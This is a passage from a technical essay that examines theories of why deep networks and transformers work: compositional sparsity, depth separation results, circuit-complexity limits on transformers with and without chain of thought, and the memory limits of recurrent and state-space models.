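Poggio has restated the result several times. In *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, Poggio and Xu (2025) conceded that some earlier statements "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading" and set out to give proper definitions and proofs. But in January 2026, *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) defined compositional sparsity with a fixed depth, which the theorem does not guarantee. If each part reads three inputs and the depth is ten, the output can depend on at most 3^10 = 59,049 inputs, fewer than the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 image. Parity depends on every input bit, so it would fail this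 definition once the input was long enough. The March 2026 draft of Poggio's book, which he wrote with Gemini and ChatGPT and warns contains errors, is more careful in separating a "safe" result for inputs on a discrete grid from a "conditional" one for continuous functions.

### From circuits to neural networks

Most units in a modern neural network add up their weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. For bits x and y, one such unit computes AND as max(0, x + y − 1), and another computes NOT x as 1 − x. Every other gate can be built from these two. Replacing each gate of the circuit with these units gives a neural network of about the same size, with few connections per unit, whose output matches the circuit's whenever every input is exactly 0 or 1.

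Poggio also relies on an older line of work that treats the parts as smooth functions, which a network can only approximate. To get within ε of an arbitrary function of one variable, one can divide the variable's range into about 1/ε intervals and store a value for each. With d variables, the intervals become (1/ε)^d boxes, and this exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Smooth functions need fewer parameters. The usual estimate for networks with one hidden layer is ε^(−d/r), where r is the number of bounded derivatives. If the function consists of s parts with k inputs each, a deep network with the same structure needs only about s × ε^(−k/r) parameters.

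Poggio's example has 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and r = 1, which gives an estimate of 10^1000 parameters for a shallow network. If the inputs feed into a binary tree of 999 parts with two inputs each, the estimate for a deep network is about 100,000 parameters.

That figure assumes that errors do not build up along the way. Suppose there are L layers, each approximated to within ε, and each can magnify a difference in its input by up to a factor K. Poggio bounds the total error by L × K^(L−1) × ε. With K = 2 and L = 20, that is 20 × 2^19, or about ten million times ε. (Adding up the separate contributions gives 2^20 − 1, about one million, so the bound is rather generous.)

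Error magnification can greatly increase the size of the network. The binary tree has ten layers, and with K = 2 the bound is 5,120 times ε. To keep the final error at 0.1, each part must be 5,120 times more accurate. For parts with two inputs, the estimate rises by the square of that factor, from 100,000 parameters to about 2.6 trillion, which is still far below 10^1000. But the depth of the unrolled Turing machine grows polynomially with the input, and at that depth the smooth estimate becomes exponential again unless the layers do not magnify errors. The guarantee for all efficiently computable functions therefore comes from the exact gates, and the favorable approximation rates apply to a narrower class.

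### Functions that need depth

These results show that a deep network is enough, but not that depth is necessary. The estimate for shallow networks is a worst case over all smooth functions of d variables, most of which don't break into small parts. Some compositionally sparse functions don't need depth. For example, a single unit can compute the sum of 1,000 numbers.

Poggio cites two proofs from 2016 that some functions need depth. Matus Telgarsky's *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1/2 to 1. Two units can compute it. Each time the function is applied to its own output, the number of straight pieces in the graph doubles. Applying it 20 times takes only 40 units and produces a zigzag with 2^20, or about a million, pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds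 at most one bend, so the network needs over a million units to produce the same graph. Telgarsky proved a more general version, in which networks with about k³ layers compute functions that networks with about k layers cannot approximate unless they have about 2^k units.

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, compares networks with one and two hidden layers on a function that depends only on a point's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the square of each coordinate in the first layer, then add the squares and apply a function of one variable in the second. Eldan and Shamir proved that with one hidden layer, the number of units needed to approximate the same function grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

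Neither result depends on an unproven conjecture. However, both concern functions chosen to make shallow networks fail, and a zigzag with a million pieces has little in common with a practical task such as detecting a cat in a photograph. The type of unit also matters. Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity at polynomial size, but a network with one hidden layer of threshold units can. Unit i switches on if at least i of the bits are ones, and the output adds the units' values with alternating signs. For 1,024 bits, the network needs 1,024 hidden units.

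For networks of threshold units with binary inputs, nobody has proved that any problem in P needs depth that grows with the input if the network's size stays polynomial. Depth is necessary for representing some efficiently computable functions compactly, but not all of them, so Poggio's claim that it is a "mathematical necessity" for such functions is false in general. The claim is unproven for the functions that matter in practice.

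### How much follows from the theorem

Unrolling a Turing machine into a circuit is a standard simulation, and Poggio cites two textbooks for it. One of its consequences appears in his draft book under the heading "Small circuits (tautological)". He and his colleagues add the connection to approximation by neural networks.

The theorem is too broad to explain why learning succeeds. It covers every function a computer can evaluate quickly, including ciphers that nobody can learn from examples if one-way functions exist. Cat recognition and these ciphers both break into small parts, so that property cannot explain why only cat recognition is learnable.

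Poggio argues that the theory applies to all AI systems because they run on digital computers. Strictly, a program can run on a computer without being efficient, as AIXItl would, but trained networks are fast enough in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish networks that work from those that fail, or deep networks from shallow ones. Poggio is less sure that the theory applies to brains. Language and reasoning seem compositional to him, but emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may depend on tightly coupled processes that no computer can simulate efficiently. If so, language would be easier to reproduce in machines than moods. This is speculation, and he presents it as an open question.

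The definition also doesn't limit the number of parts at any single input size. Each image in CIFAR, a standard test set, consists of 3,072 numbers. A polynomial bound such as d^10 would allow about 10^35 parts for an input of that size, more than any machine could hold.

The theorem also does not determine a particular decomposition. Parity, for example, can be computed by a circuit that takes the bits one at a time or by a far shallower one that combines them in pairs. The decomposition produced by the proof depends on the starting program and takes the form of a grid of tape cells, with no recognisable edges, eyes or faces. An engineer therefore cannot use the theorem to decide how many layers to use or what each should read. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question which of the many possible decompositions a trained network ends up with, and why. In his draft book, Poggio proposes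 the further constraint that the same parts should be reusable in many functions.

Finally, a small network may exist without anyone being able to find it. At the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion, Aaronson added to his essay that an efficient program that passes the Turing test could exist but be computationally intractable to find. Danhofer and colleagues likewise consider compositional sparsity necessary for efficient representation but insufficient for efficient learning.

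### Convolution and attention as sparse structure

They answer that learners need hints about the right decomposition. Training data can supply these hints by including intermediate results, so that each part becomes a separate, small learning problem. Eran Malach proved a related theorem about next-word predictors in 2023. The architecture can also supply hints, and this is where the theory comes closest to explaining design features.

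Danhofer and colleagues think convolution succeeds in vision because each filter reads only a small patch of the image. The usual explanation is that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so a network should use the same filter everywhere. Fully connecting two layers of 32 by 32 units takes 1,048,576 weights. If each unit reads only a 3-by-3 patch, about 9,200 remain, and if all units also share the same filter, nine remain. Danhofer and colleagues cite guarantees about performance on new data that become much tighter when the weights are sparse and that do not depend on sharing. This supports their explanation but does not show what makes real networks accurate. Sharing cuts the number of weights by a far larger factor in this example, and it would be surprising if it contributed nothing.

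In text, the relevant word may be far away, so fixed patches are less useful. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention, which calculates for each word how much weight to give the others. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that attention learns to select a few relevant words for each input, which provides a flexible kind of sparsity. This is only approximately true, because standard attention gives some weight to every word available to it. Danhofer and colleagues also cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence that language models compose small steps. When asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model formed an internal representation of Texas as an intermediate step to answering "Austin".

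Attention, like convolution, was in wide use before anyone explained it this way. But Poggio does make one prediction, about the layers of a transformer that process each word separately. Engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in these layers, until each row and column has only about k left, where k is the number of inputs to a part and doesn't depend on the layer's width. He considers this consistent with reports that language models tolerate the removal of up to 99% of their weights in some regimes. But in a layer 4,096 units wide, the remaining 1% is still about 41 weights per row, and a single model can't show whether that number would stay the same at other widths. Testing the prediction would require comparing models of different widths.

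Even a failed test would not refute the theorem, which guarantees only that a sparse network exists. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, and it may settle on a dense network that computes the same function. Danhofer and colleagues report that it can discover which inputs matter at the first layer, but they leave open whether it finds the intermediate parts. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports rather discouraging results from experiments that alternate between pruning networks and retraining them. Compositional solutions appear only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Outside that range, training produces fragmented solutions without any outward sign of failure.

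### Genericity

Poggio and Gabrieli propose their second principle, genericity, to explain why gradient descent succeeds as often as it does. They call a function generic if its character does not depend on the choice of origin for its input variables. They expect such functions to contain simple components, such as linear terms, that are large enough for training to detect.

If three variables are independent and average zero, their product x₁x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with each variable and with the product of each pair, so a learner that looks for simple patterns finds none. Adding 0.5 to each variable changes the function to (x₁ + 0.5)(x₂ + 0.5)(x₃ + 0.5), which expands to the original product, plus 0.5 times the product of each pair, plus 0.25 times each variable, plus a constant. The learner can then learn the single variables first, then the pairs, then the full product. Complexity theorists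 call functions with this structure staircase functions, and for some networks they have proved that gradient descent learns them in polynomial time.

A shift helps most when the function depends on few variables, because the ladder gets weaker as the product gets longer. For 20 variables, the same shift gives each single variable a coefficient of 0.5^19, about two in a million, which would disappear in the noise of any ordinary training run.

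*Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) comes closest to proving something like genericity. Its targets depend on a single hidden direction w in a space of d dimensions, and the learner has to find w from points x and noisy values of f(w·x). When the points follow the standard bell-shaped distribution around zero, the difficulty depends on the information exponent k, which is the degree of the simplest component of f. Up to logarithmic factors, gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d examples if k is 1 or 2, and about d^(k−1) if k is higher.

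For instance, the function z³ − 3z has no linear component under this distribution, and its exponent is 3. Learning it in 1,000 dimensions requires on the order of a million examples. Replacing z with z + 0.5 introduces a linear component with coefficient 0.75, which reduces the requirement to on the order of a thousand examples.

Cornacchia and colleagues proved that a random shift has this effect for a broad class of functions, with a bound on the linear component that does not depend on the function. If f is known, their algorithm needs on the order of d ln² d examples. It succeeds with probability close to one half, which is the best one can expect because half of all random starting points point away from the hidden direction. If f is unknown, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d² log d examples. If the inputs are bits and the function depends on only a few of them,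 about d² examples are enough.

They suggest that because nature is noisy, such shifts may already account for some of the success of gradient descent, but concede that this explanation is not entirely satisfactory. The shift changes the problem during training, so they had to adapt the algorithms. When f is known, the learner trains first on shifted data and then on ordinary data. Along the hidden direction, the shift is also typically as large as the spread of the data.

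The targets are also much simpler than those in Poggio's first principle, because functions of one direction or of a few bits have no deep hierarchy of parts. Cornacchia and colleagues leave open even the case of several hidden directions with Gaussian data. Genericity for deep compositions remains a conjecture. If one-way functions exist, it cannot hold for every efficiently computable function, since a good cipher is hard to learn no matter where the origin is placed.

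## Why transformers need to write out intermediate steps

Unrolling a Turing machine produces a circuit that gets deeper as the input gets longer, but a transformer has the same number of layers whether the prompt is a sentence or a novel. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 32 layers in a small version and 80 in a larger one. If a task takes more dependent steps than the layers can perform, the model needs another way to perform the extra steps. One way is chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer and then reads back. Each word or piece of a word that it writes gives it another pass through all its layers.

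### One pass through the layers

A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token and its position by a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token from the final vector at the last position.

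A transformer processes all positions in a layer at once, because each position needs only the output of the previous layer. The longest chain of dependent steps therefore depends on the number of layers, however long the text is. In a recurrent network, which passes a running state from each word to the next, the chain is as long as the text. The transformer's shorter chain makes it fast to train, since thousands of processors can work on different parts of a document at the same time.

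Theorists study what a computation of this shape can do by comparing it with circuits of threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) k of their input bits are ones. The complexity class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and at most polynomially many gates. These include parity, adding many numbers, multiplication and division. Circuits with the same limits but only AND, OR and NOT gates define the smaller class AC0, which does not contain parity.

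Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass stays inside TC0 if it has logarithmic precision. This means that each number inside it has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens log n is about 20, so the model can still store any position in the text. In outline, the proof replaces every part of the transformer with a threshold circuit:

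1. The vector at one position has a fixed number of entries, so it holds c log n bits for some constant c. A table of any function of those bits has n^c rows, which is polynomial, and a circuit of small fixed depth can look up the answer.
2. Attention also has to add up n numbers and divide, and threshold circuits can do both in fixed depth.
3. Copying these circuits for every position makes a layer. Stacking the layers multiplies the depth by the number of layers, which does not depend on n.

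The theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real transformer may still solve small cases of a problem outside TC0. Usually, nobody can prove that a problem is outside TC0. For instance, if TC0 is smaller than P, no one-pass transformer can compute the output of arbitrary circuits of every size, but no one has proved that TC0 is smaller than even NP.

According to the 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results still place transformers without chain of thought inside TC0.

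### Shuffling five cups

Composing permutations is the standard example of a problem that probably needs more depth. Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and the task is to give their final order after n instructions, each of which rearranges them. For example, if the first instruction swaps the first two cups, the second moves the first cup to the end, and the third swaps the first two again, the row goes from ABCDE to BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB.

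Following the list takes n steps. A faster method uses the fact that two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. One can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 instructions take 10 rounds. For parity, threshold gates can avoid these rounds by counting the ones, but counting is little help with the cups, since the order of the instructions matters. (If the first two instructions change places, the row ends as BCDEA.)

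Order also matters with four cups, yet a threshold circuit of fixed depth exists for four cups, so order can't be the whole explanation. David Barrington found the difference in 1986. Suppose we perform a shuffle X, then a shuffle Y, then the reverse of X, then the reverse of Y. If we leave out X and its reverse, Y and its reverse cancel and the cups return to where they were. The same happens if we leave out Y and its reverse. The cups can end up somewhere else only when both shuffles are present, so the sequence works like an AND gate. With five cups, we can choose X and Y so that the result is a shuffle of the same kind, which can then serve as the X of a larger AND gate. With four or fewer, repeating this always ends in shuffles that cancel completely.

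A list of shuffles can therefore simulate a circuit. Each level of two-input gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes a list of at most about a million shuffles. If the depth grows only like log n, the length of the list stays polynomial. So if a threshold circuit of fixed depth could track five cups, threshold circuits of fixed depth could solve every problem in NC1, the class that log-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve, and TC0 would equal NC1. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

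### How much power each written step adds

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the order of the cups after every instruction. On each pass it has to find the last order it wrote and the next instruction, then combine them. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible shuffles, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every combination, however long the list is. The number of layers stays fixed while the number of passes grows with n.

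Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps:

| Steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, such as the five cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
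| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine using one token per step. Each token records what the machine writes and which way its head moves. The transformer finds the head's position by adding up all the moves so far, then reads the tape there by looking for the latest token that wrote to that position. Attention computes averages, so the transformer gets the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens so far. This divisor changes with each token, so the same tape position can get different values at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by rescaling the vectors to a standard length, which removes the divisor.

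The construction needs an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and keeps a token from attending to itself. It also needs a slightly more general normalisation step than usual. Trained transformers don't meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes what the design permits, which may differ from what models learn in training. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much compute to be practical. The equivalence with P has nonetheless become a standard reference point, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) restates it in its account of the field.

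*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler construction. A transformer with T written steps can evaluate any circuit of T gates by computing one gate per step and writing down its value. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Since every efficiently computable function has a polynomial-size circuit, the small parts in Poggio's theorem can become the tokens of a chain of thought. However, the position vectors contain the whole circuit, so each input length may need a different network.

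Ten binary tokens allow only 1,024 different chains, so a wide circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written at that point. If the number of tokens grows like log n, the number of possible chains is polynomial, so the whole procedure stays in TC0. With a thousand tokens there are 2^1000 chains, which is too many to try in parallel.

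### An experiment with and without the steps

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, in which the model adds up a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by 2 or 7, is easy to do in parallel. The other three are probably serial: composing permutations of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and finding the output of a circuit. Every network had a width of 512 and eight attention heads, but the number of layers varied. Each trained for a million steps, with 64 new examples per step.

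Chains of thought might help only because they give the learner more information about the task. To separate this effect from the benefit of reading intermediate results back, Li and colleagues trained each network in one of three ways. Some networks learned from the final answer alone. Others learned to write the intermediate results and could read them back. The third group, called the "hint" group, had to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions but could not read them back.

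On the permutation task, networks without a chain of thought mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing one of five places. Only the networks that could read back their own steps did well. Chain of thought beat hints on all three serial tasks, by a wide margin when the networks had few layers, and with it a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On modular addition, shallow networks with hints also handled lists of reasonable length.

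The hint group makes this a well-designed experiment, and the pattern is the one the theory predicts. It can't show that the failures were due to TC0, though. Each network saw lists of only one length, and for any single length a deep enough transformer that solves the task in one pass does exist. The repeated squaring used primes below 1,000, so the sequence soon repeats itself and a large table could hold all the answers. Li and colleagues admit that their version doesn't quite satisfy the conditions under which cryptographers believe squaring to be serial. Some of the failures may therefore have been failures to learn. (Why intermediate steps make learning easier is a separate question.)

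### Limits that need no conjecture

Li and colleagues proved one limit without relying on a conjecture. If the number of bits in each number stays constant as the text grows, a one-pass transformer falls into AC0 and cannot compute parity on long inputs. A chain of thought makes such a transformer strictly more powerful. Real models have constant precision. For example, BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it can't divide its attention exactly equally among 257 tokens. But the limit only applies to sufficiently long inputs, and the networks in the experiment computed parity in 16-bit arithmetic without difficulty.

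In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first unconditional limit on multi-layer models whose numerical precision grows with the length of the text. Their task is a chain of lookups. A prompt might list rivers and the seas they flow into, then cities and their rivers, then people and their cities, and finally ask which sea the river in Anna's city reaches. The model has to use these lists in reverse order. A standard language model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so when it processes the list of seas, it cannot take account of Anna or her city.

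Chen and colleagues treat the parts of the prompt as people who exchange short messages, with one round of messages per layer. The length of a message depends on the number of attention heads H, the number of entries d that each head handles, and the number of bits p in each entry. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out L lookups if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

A very small transformer can do the task if it has one more layer, or if it has only a single layer but writes a chain of thought of L steps. The proof of the limit depends on tokens being unable to see later tokens. Proving a comparable limit for models in which every token sees the whole prompt would solve a famous open problem about circuits.

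The inequality never holds at practical sizes. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, and a model with 4,096 entries per vector and 16 bits per entry has H × d × p = 65,536, so the theorem would apply only to prompts longer than 10^1233 tokens. Chen and colleagues showed that a limit of this kind can be proved, which many theorists had doubted, but an engineer can't use it to choose the number of layers.

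### Adding depth instead of text

Since combining shuffles in pairs takes only log n rounds, a model whose depth grows like log n should be able to track the cups without writing anything. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves this for looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Eight layers repeated log₂ n times, plus nine at the end, can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input. For 1,024 shuffles, that is 89 layers. A chain of thought of about ten steps would not be enough, because chains that short leave the model in TC0.

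An ordinary transformer without loops needs about 4 log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

They have a similar result for checking whether a network of n points contains a path from one point to another. The model first marks the pairs of points that are one link apart, then those up to two links apart, then four, doubling the distance each round. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. Their conclusion that 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion points, making the limit "practically unbounded", is therefore too generous.

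To see what trained networks do, they used shuffles of five objects that amount to an even number of swaps, of which there are 60. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles. For each depth they recorded the longest list on which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit the formula

layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8,

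with a correlation (r²) of 0.93. So doubling the length of the list costs about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. The constant is very different, however. The fitted line gives a length of about 310 for 24 layers, while the construction guarantees only 16. Training evidently found better solutions at these depths than the theorists did, so their formula is a poor guide to how many layers a real network needs, even though it is right about the growth.

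Widening the networks helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer one. The trend comes from only four widths, but the difference is so large that the conclusion seems safe for this task.

A model can also reason in its hidden states, by feeding its final vector back in without turning it into a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can perform every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. If the number of rounds is logarithmic, they can do strictly more, assuming the usual conjectures hold.

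By complexity class, loops and hidden states are the better design, but written steps have advantages that this measure leaves out. When a training text already contains the steps, a transformer can process them all at once, and it works one step at a time only when it writes its own. The training text doesn't contain hidden vectors, so the model has to compute them in order even during training. People can also read a chain of thought, and existing models can produce one without changing their architecture.

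### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that progress on many important problems requires longer chains of dependent steps, which more parallel computation cannot replace. They call a problem inherently serial if polynomial-size threshold circuits cannot solve it even when their depth grows as a power of log n. Under this standard, which is stricter than the one Li and colleagues use, composing permutations counts as parallel because log n rounds are enough.

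Liu and colleagues classify cellular automata, the motion of many colliding bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions as serial problems. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at each step according to their neighbours. Under a simple set of eight rules known as Rule 110, such a row can carry out any computation, and so can colliding billiard balls. A general shortcut for predicting either system would therefore be a shortcut for every problem in P, and most theorists believe no such shortcut exists.

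The case that mathematical questions require intermediate steps is weaker. Liu and colleagues observe that a school word problem resembles a small arithmetic circuit, and that evaluating arithmetic circuits is as hard as any problem in P. But that result concerns the worst case for circuits of unlimited size, and a typical word problem has only a few steps. Liu and colleagues concede that many instances of a serial problem may have parallel solutions, and that an approximate answer is often good enough.

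Their empirical evidence comes from other people's experiments. In one, a control network with 8 layers and a width of 256 moved a simulated humanoid better than a network with 4 layers and a width of 4,096. In another, longer chains of thought beat majority voting among shorter ones on four sets of mathematics problems, using the same total number of tokens. These results favour serial computation over two particular uses of parallel computation, and majority voting is a crude one because the separate attempts never exchange information.

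Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it over many successive steps, can solve only problems in TC0 if the network that removes the noise is in TC0. This holds even with infinitely many steps, because a well-trained model gets close to its final answer after a limited number of steps, and further steps only refine it. The result agrees with earlier findings that image quality stops improving after about 300 steps and that one language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem covers answers of a fixed size, so it does not apply if a diffusion model writes an answer that gets longer as the problem grows.

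In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that every architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer has similar limits. Acting on this hypothesis means giving up some of the parallelism that made transformers successful. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025), which takes up the hypothesis and trains a recurrent model, reports that this kind of training is close to a worst case for current hardware. Optimisation can remove some overhead, but little can be done about how training time grows with sequence length.

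### Theorems that came after the method

Engineers had models write out intermediate steps before theorists explained why this helps. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpads, on which a model writes its working, and in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues popularised chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues used circuit complexity to explain why the method works. Merrill and Sabharwal published their own analysis later that year and described chain of thought as a method that had already succeeded in practice.

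Jorge Pérez and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that a transformer with unlimited precision can imitate any Turing machine by generating one output after another. But people were used to doing long calculations on paper, so nobody needed the theorem to try having a language model write out its steps.

Later theory also helps explain an earlier experimental result. Wei and colleagues found that a model that writes a row of dots in place of its reasoning does no better than one that answers directly. The dots give the model more room to compute in parallel, but they carry no result from one pass to the next, and Merrill and Sabharwal have shown that a transformer given any polynomial number of such blank tokens remains in TC0.

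The theory predicts that state-space models such as Mamba, which look recurrent, have the same limit as one-pass transformers, because their updates are simple enough to compute in parallel. It also predicts a limit on how much engineers can shorten chains of thought to save time and money. On a task like the five cups, a chain that grows only like log n adds nothing that extra width could not provide. Merrill and Sabharwal predicted, before measuring it, that depth would have to grow with the logarithm of the length.

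That last prediction is the most precise, but it concerns a task that people don't normally give language models. In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that the practical importance of the limit depends on whether the reasoning language models need falls outside TC0. An engineer who knew how many dependent steps ordinary prompts require could work out how much depth to build into the model and how much of the computation to leave to written intermediate steps.

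## How much memory a sequence model needs, and what attention costs

A chain of thought helps only if the model can find what it wrote earlier. Transformers can, because they keep a record of every token. But the record grows with the text, and the model has to compare each new token with all of it. Many engineers have therefore tried to replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Such a memory limits what the model can do, and a short proof establishes part of this limitation without relying on any conjecture.

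### Two kinds of memory

In each attention layer, a transformer calculates three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it multiplies the token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights and takes the weighted average of the values. It therefore has to store all the keys and values. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), the keys and values for a text of 32,768 tokens take up 512 MiB in a typical layer with 32 attention heads. A model with 32 such layers needs 16 GiB for that one text.

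A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed number of values, called its state, and updates them with each token. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are recurrent models with a simplified update that makes them easier to train in parallel. The recurrent layers that Merrill and colleagues used need 1.05 MiB each, however long the text is.

The two designs also differ in running time. A recurrent model does the same amount of work for every token. A transformer compares about n²/2 pairs of tokens for a text of n tokens, which is about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

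### The copying limit

Suppose that a model reads a string of random tokens and then has to repeat it. If its memory is a state of b bits, everything it writes afterwards depends on which of the 2^b possible states it is in when the string ends. It therefore has at most 2^b different replies. With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are D^L strings of length L, so the model can copy at most a fraction

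2^b / D^L

of them correctly. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, call this limit trivial, but it covers every model with a fixed-size state, however many parameters the model has and however long each update takes.

For example, a model with a state of 2^20 bits (128 KiB) and a vocabulary of 2^16 tokens can store at most 2^20 / 16 = 65,536 random tokens, because each token carries 16 bits. If the strings are one token longer than that, the model can copy at most one in 65,536 of the possible strings.

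Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens. At roughly one bit per character and four characters per token, a perfect compressor could fit about four times as much English into the same state. The limit also applies only when the input doesn't indicate in advance which information will be needed. If the question comes before the text, the model can store the question and discard everything irrelevant to it.

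The same arithmetic applies to a transformer, but its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last n tokens it wrote occur in the original, then writing the token that follows them there. This fails only if some sequence of n tokens occurs twice. In a random string of L tokens drawn from an alphabet of size D, the chance of that is less than L²/D^n, which is about one in 200,000 for 1,000 random letters and n = 8. The memory required is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum that counting allows.

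### Recall in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and then had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while a transformer that encoded positions as the construction suggests was nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens. This transformer began to fail when the strings contained repeated sequences of five or more tokens, so it had probably learned something like the lookup method.

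Pythia, a family of transformers, and Mamba models of similar sizes were also tested on finding one person's number in a made-up phone book. All the models had been trained on the same large collection of text. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), although Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

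The large Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold at least some of the texts they failed to copy, so state size alone does not explain all of the failures. The models had apparently not learned to use that space for exact recall. The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the result, but the trained models failed long before they reached its limit.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, varied the size of the memory. Their test lists pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then asks for each letter's number. The models trained on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs and were tested on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. Within each type of model, a larger memory almost always gave better recall. But recall could differ a lot between types with the same amount of memory,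 and Mamba recalled more for its memory size than the other existing designs. Arora and colleagues also proved that the number of bits any recurrent model needs for this task grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

The model Based combines exact attention over the last 64 or so tokens with linear attention over the whole text. Standard attention gives the value v_j a weight that depends on the exponential of q · k_j, where q is the query and k_j the key. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q) · φ(k_j), where φ is a fixed function. The sum over all earlier tokens then becomes φ(q) multiplied by the sum of the terms φ(k_j)v_j. That sum doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep a running total instead of storing every token.

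Arora and colleagues trained models with about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. FDA is a test of extracting facts from documents of the US Food and Drug Administration:

| Model | Tokens generated per millisecond | Perplexity | FDA accuracy | Common-sense accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 7.26 | 73.2% | 47.6% |
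| Based | 24.3 | 7.43 | 24.4% | 46.7% |
| Mamba | 25.7 | 7.48 | 12.9% | 46.8% |

The three models are almost equal on perplexity and on the common-sense questions, which are short, but on FDA the transformer is more than five times as accurate as Mamba. Comparing the models only by how well they predict text would miss most of what a model loses by having a small memory. The speed advantage depends heavily on the circumstances. At about 360 million parameters, Mamba generated text less than twice as fast as the transformer.

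### Recurrence without serial power

A recurrent model passes its state from one token to the next, so it looks well suited to tasks with many dependent steps, such as tracking the five cups. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba don't have this advantage. Both update their state h by the rule

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i,

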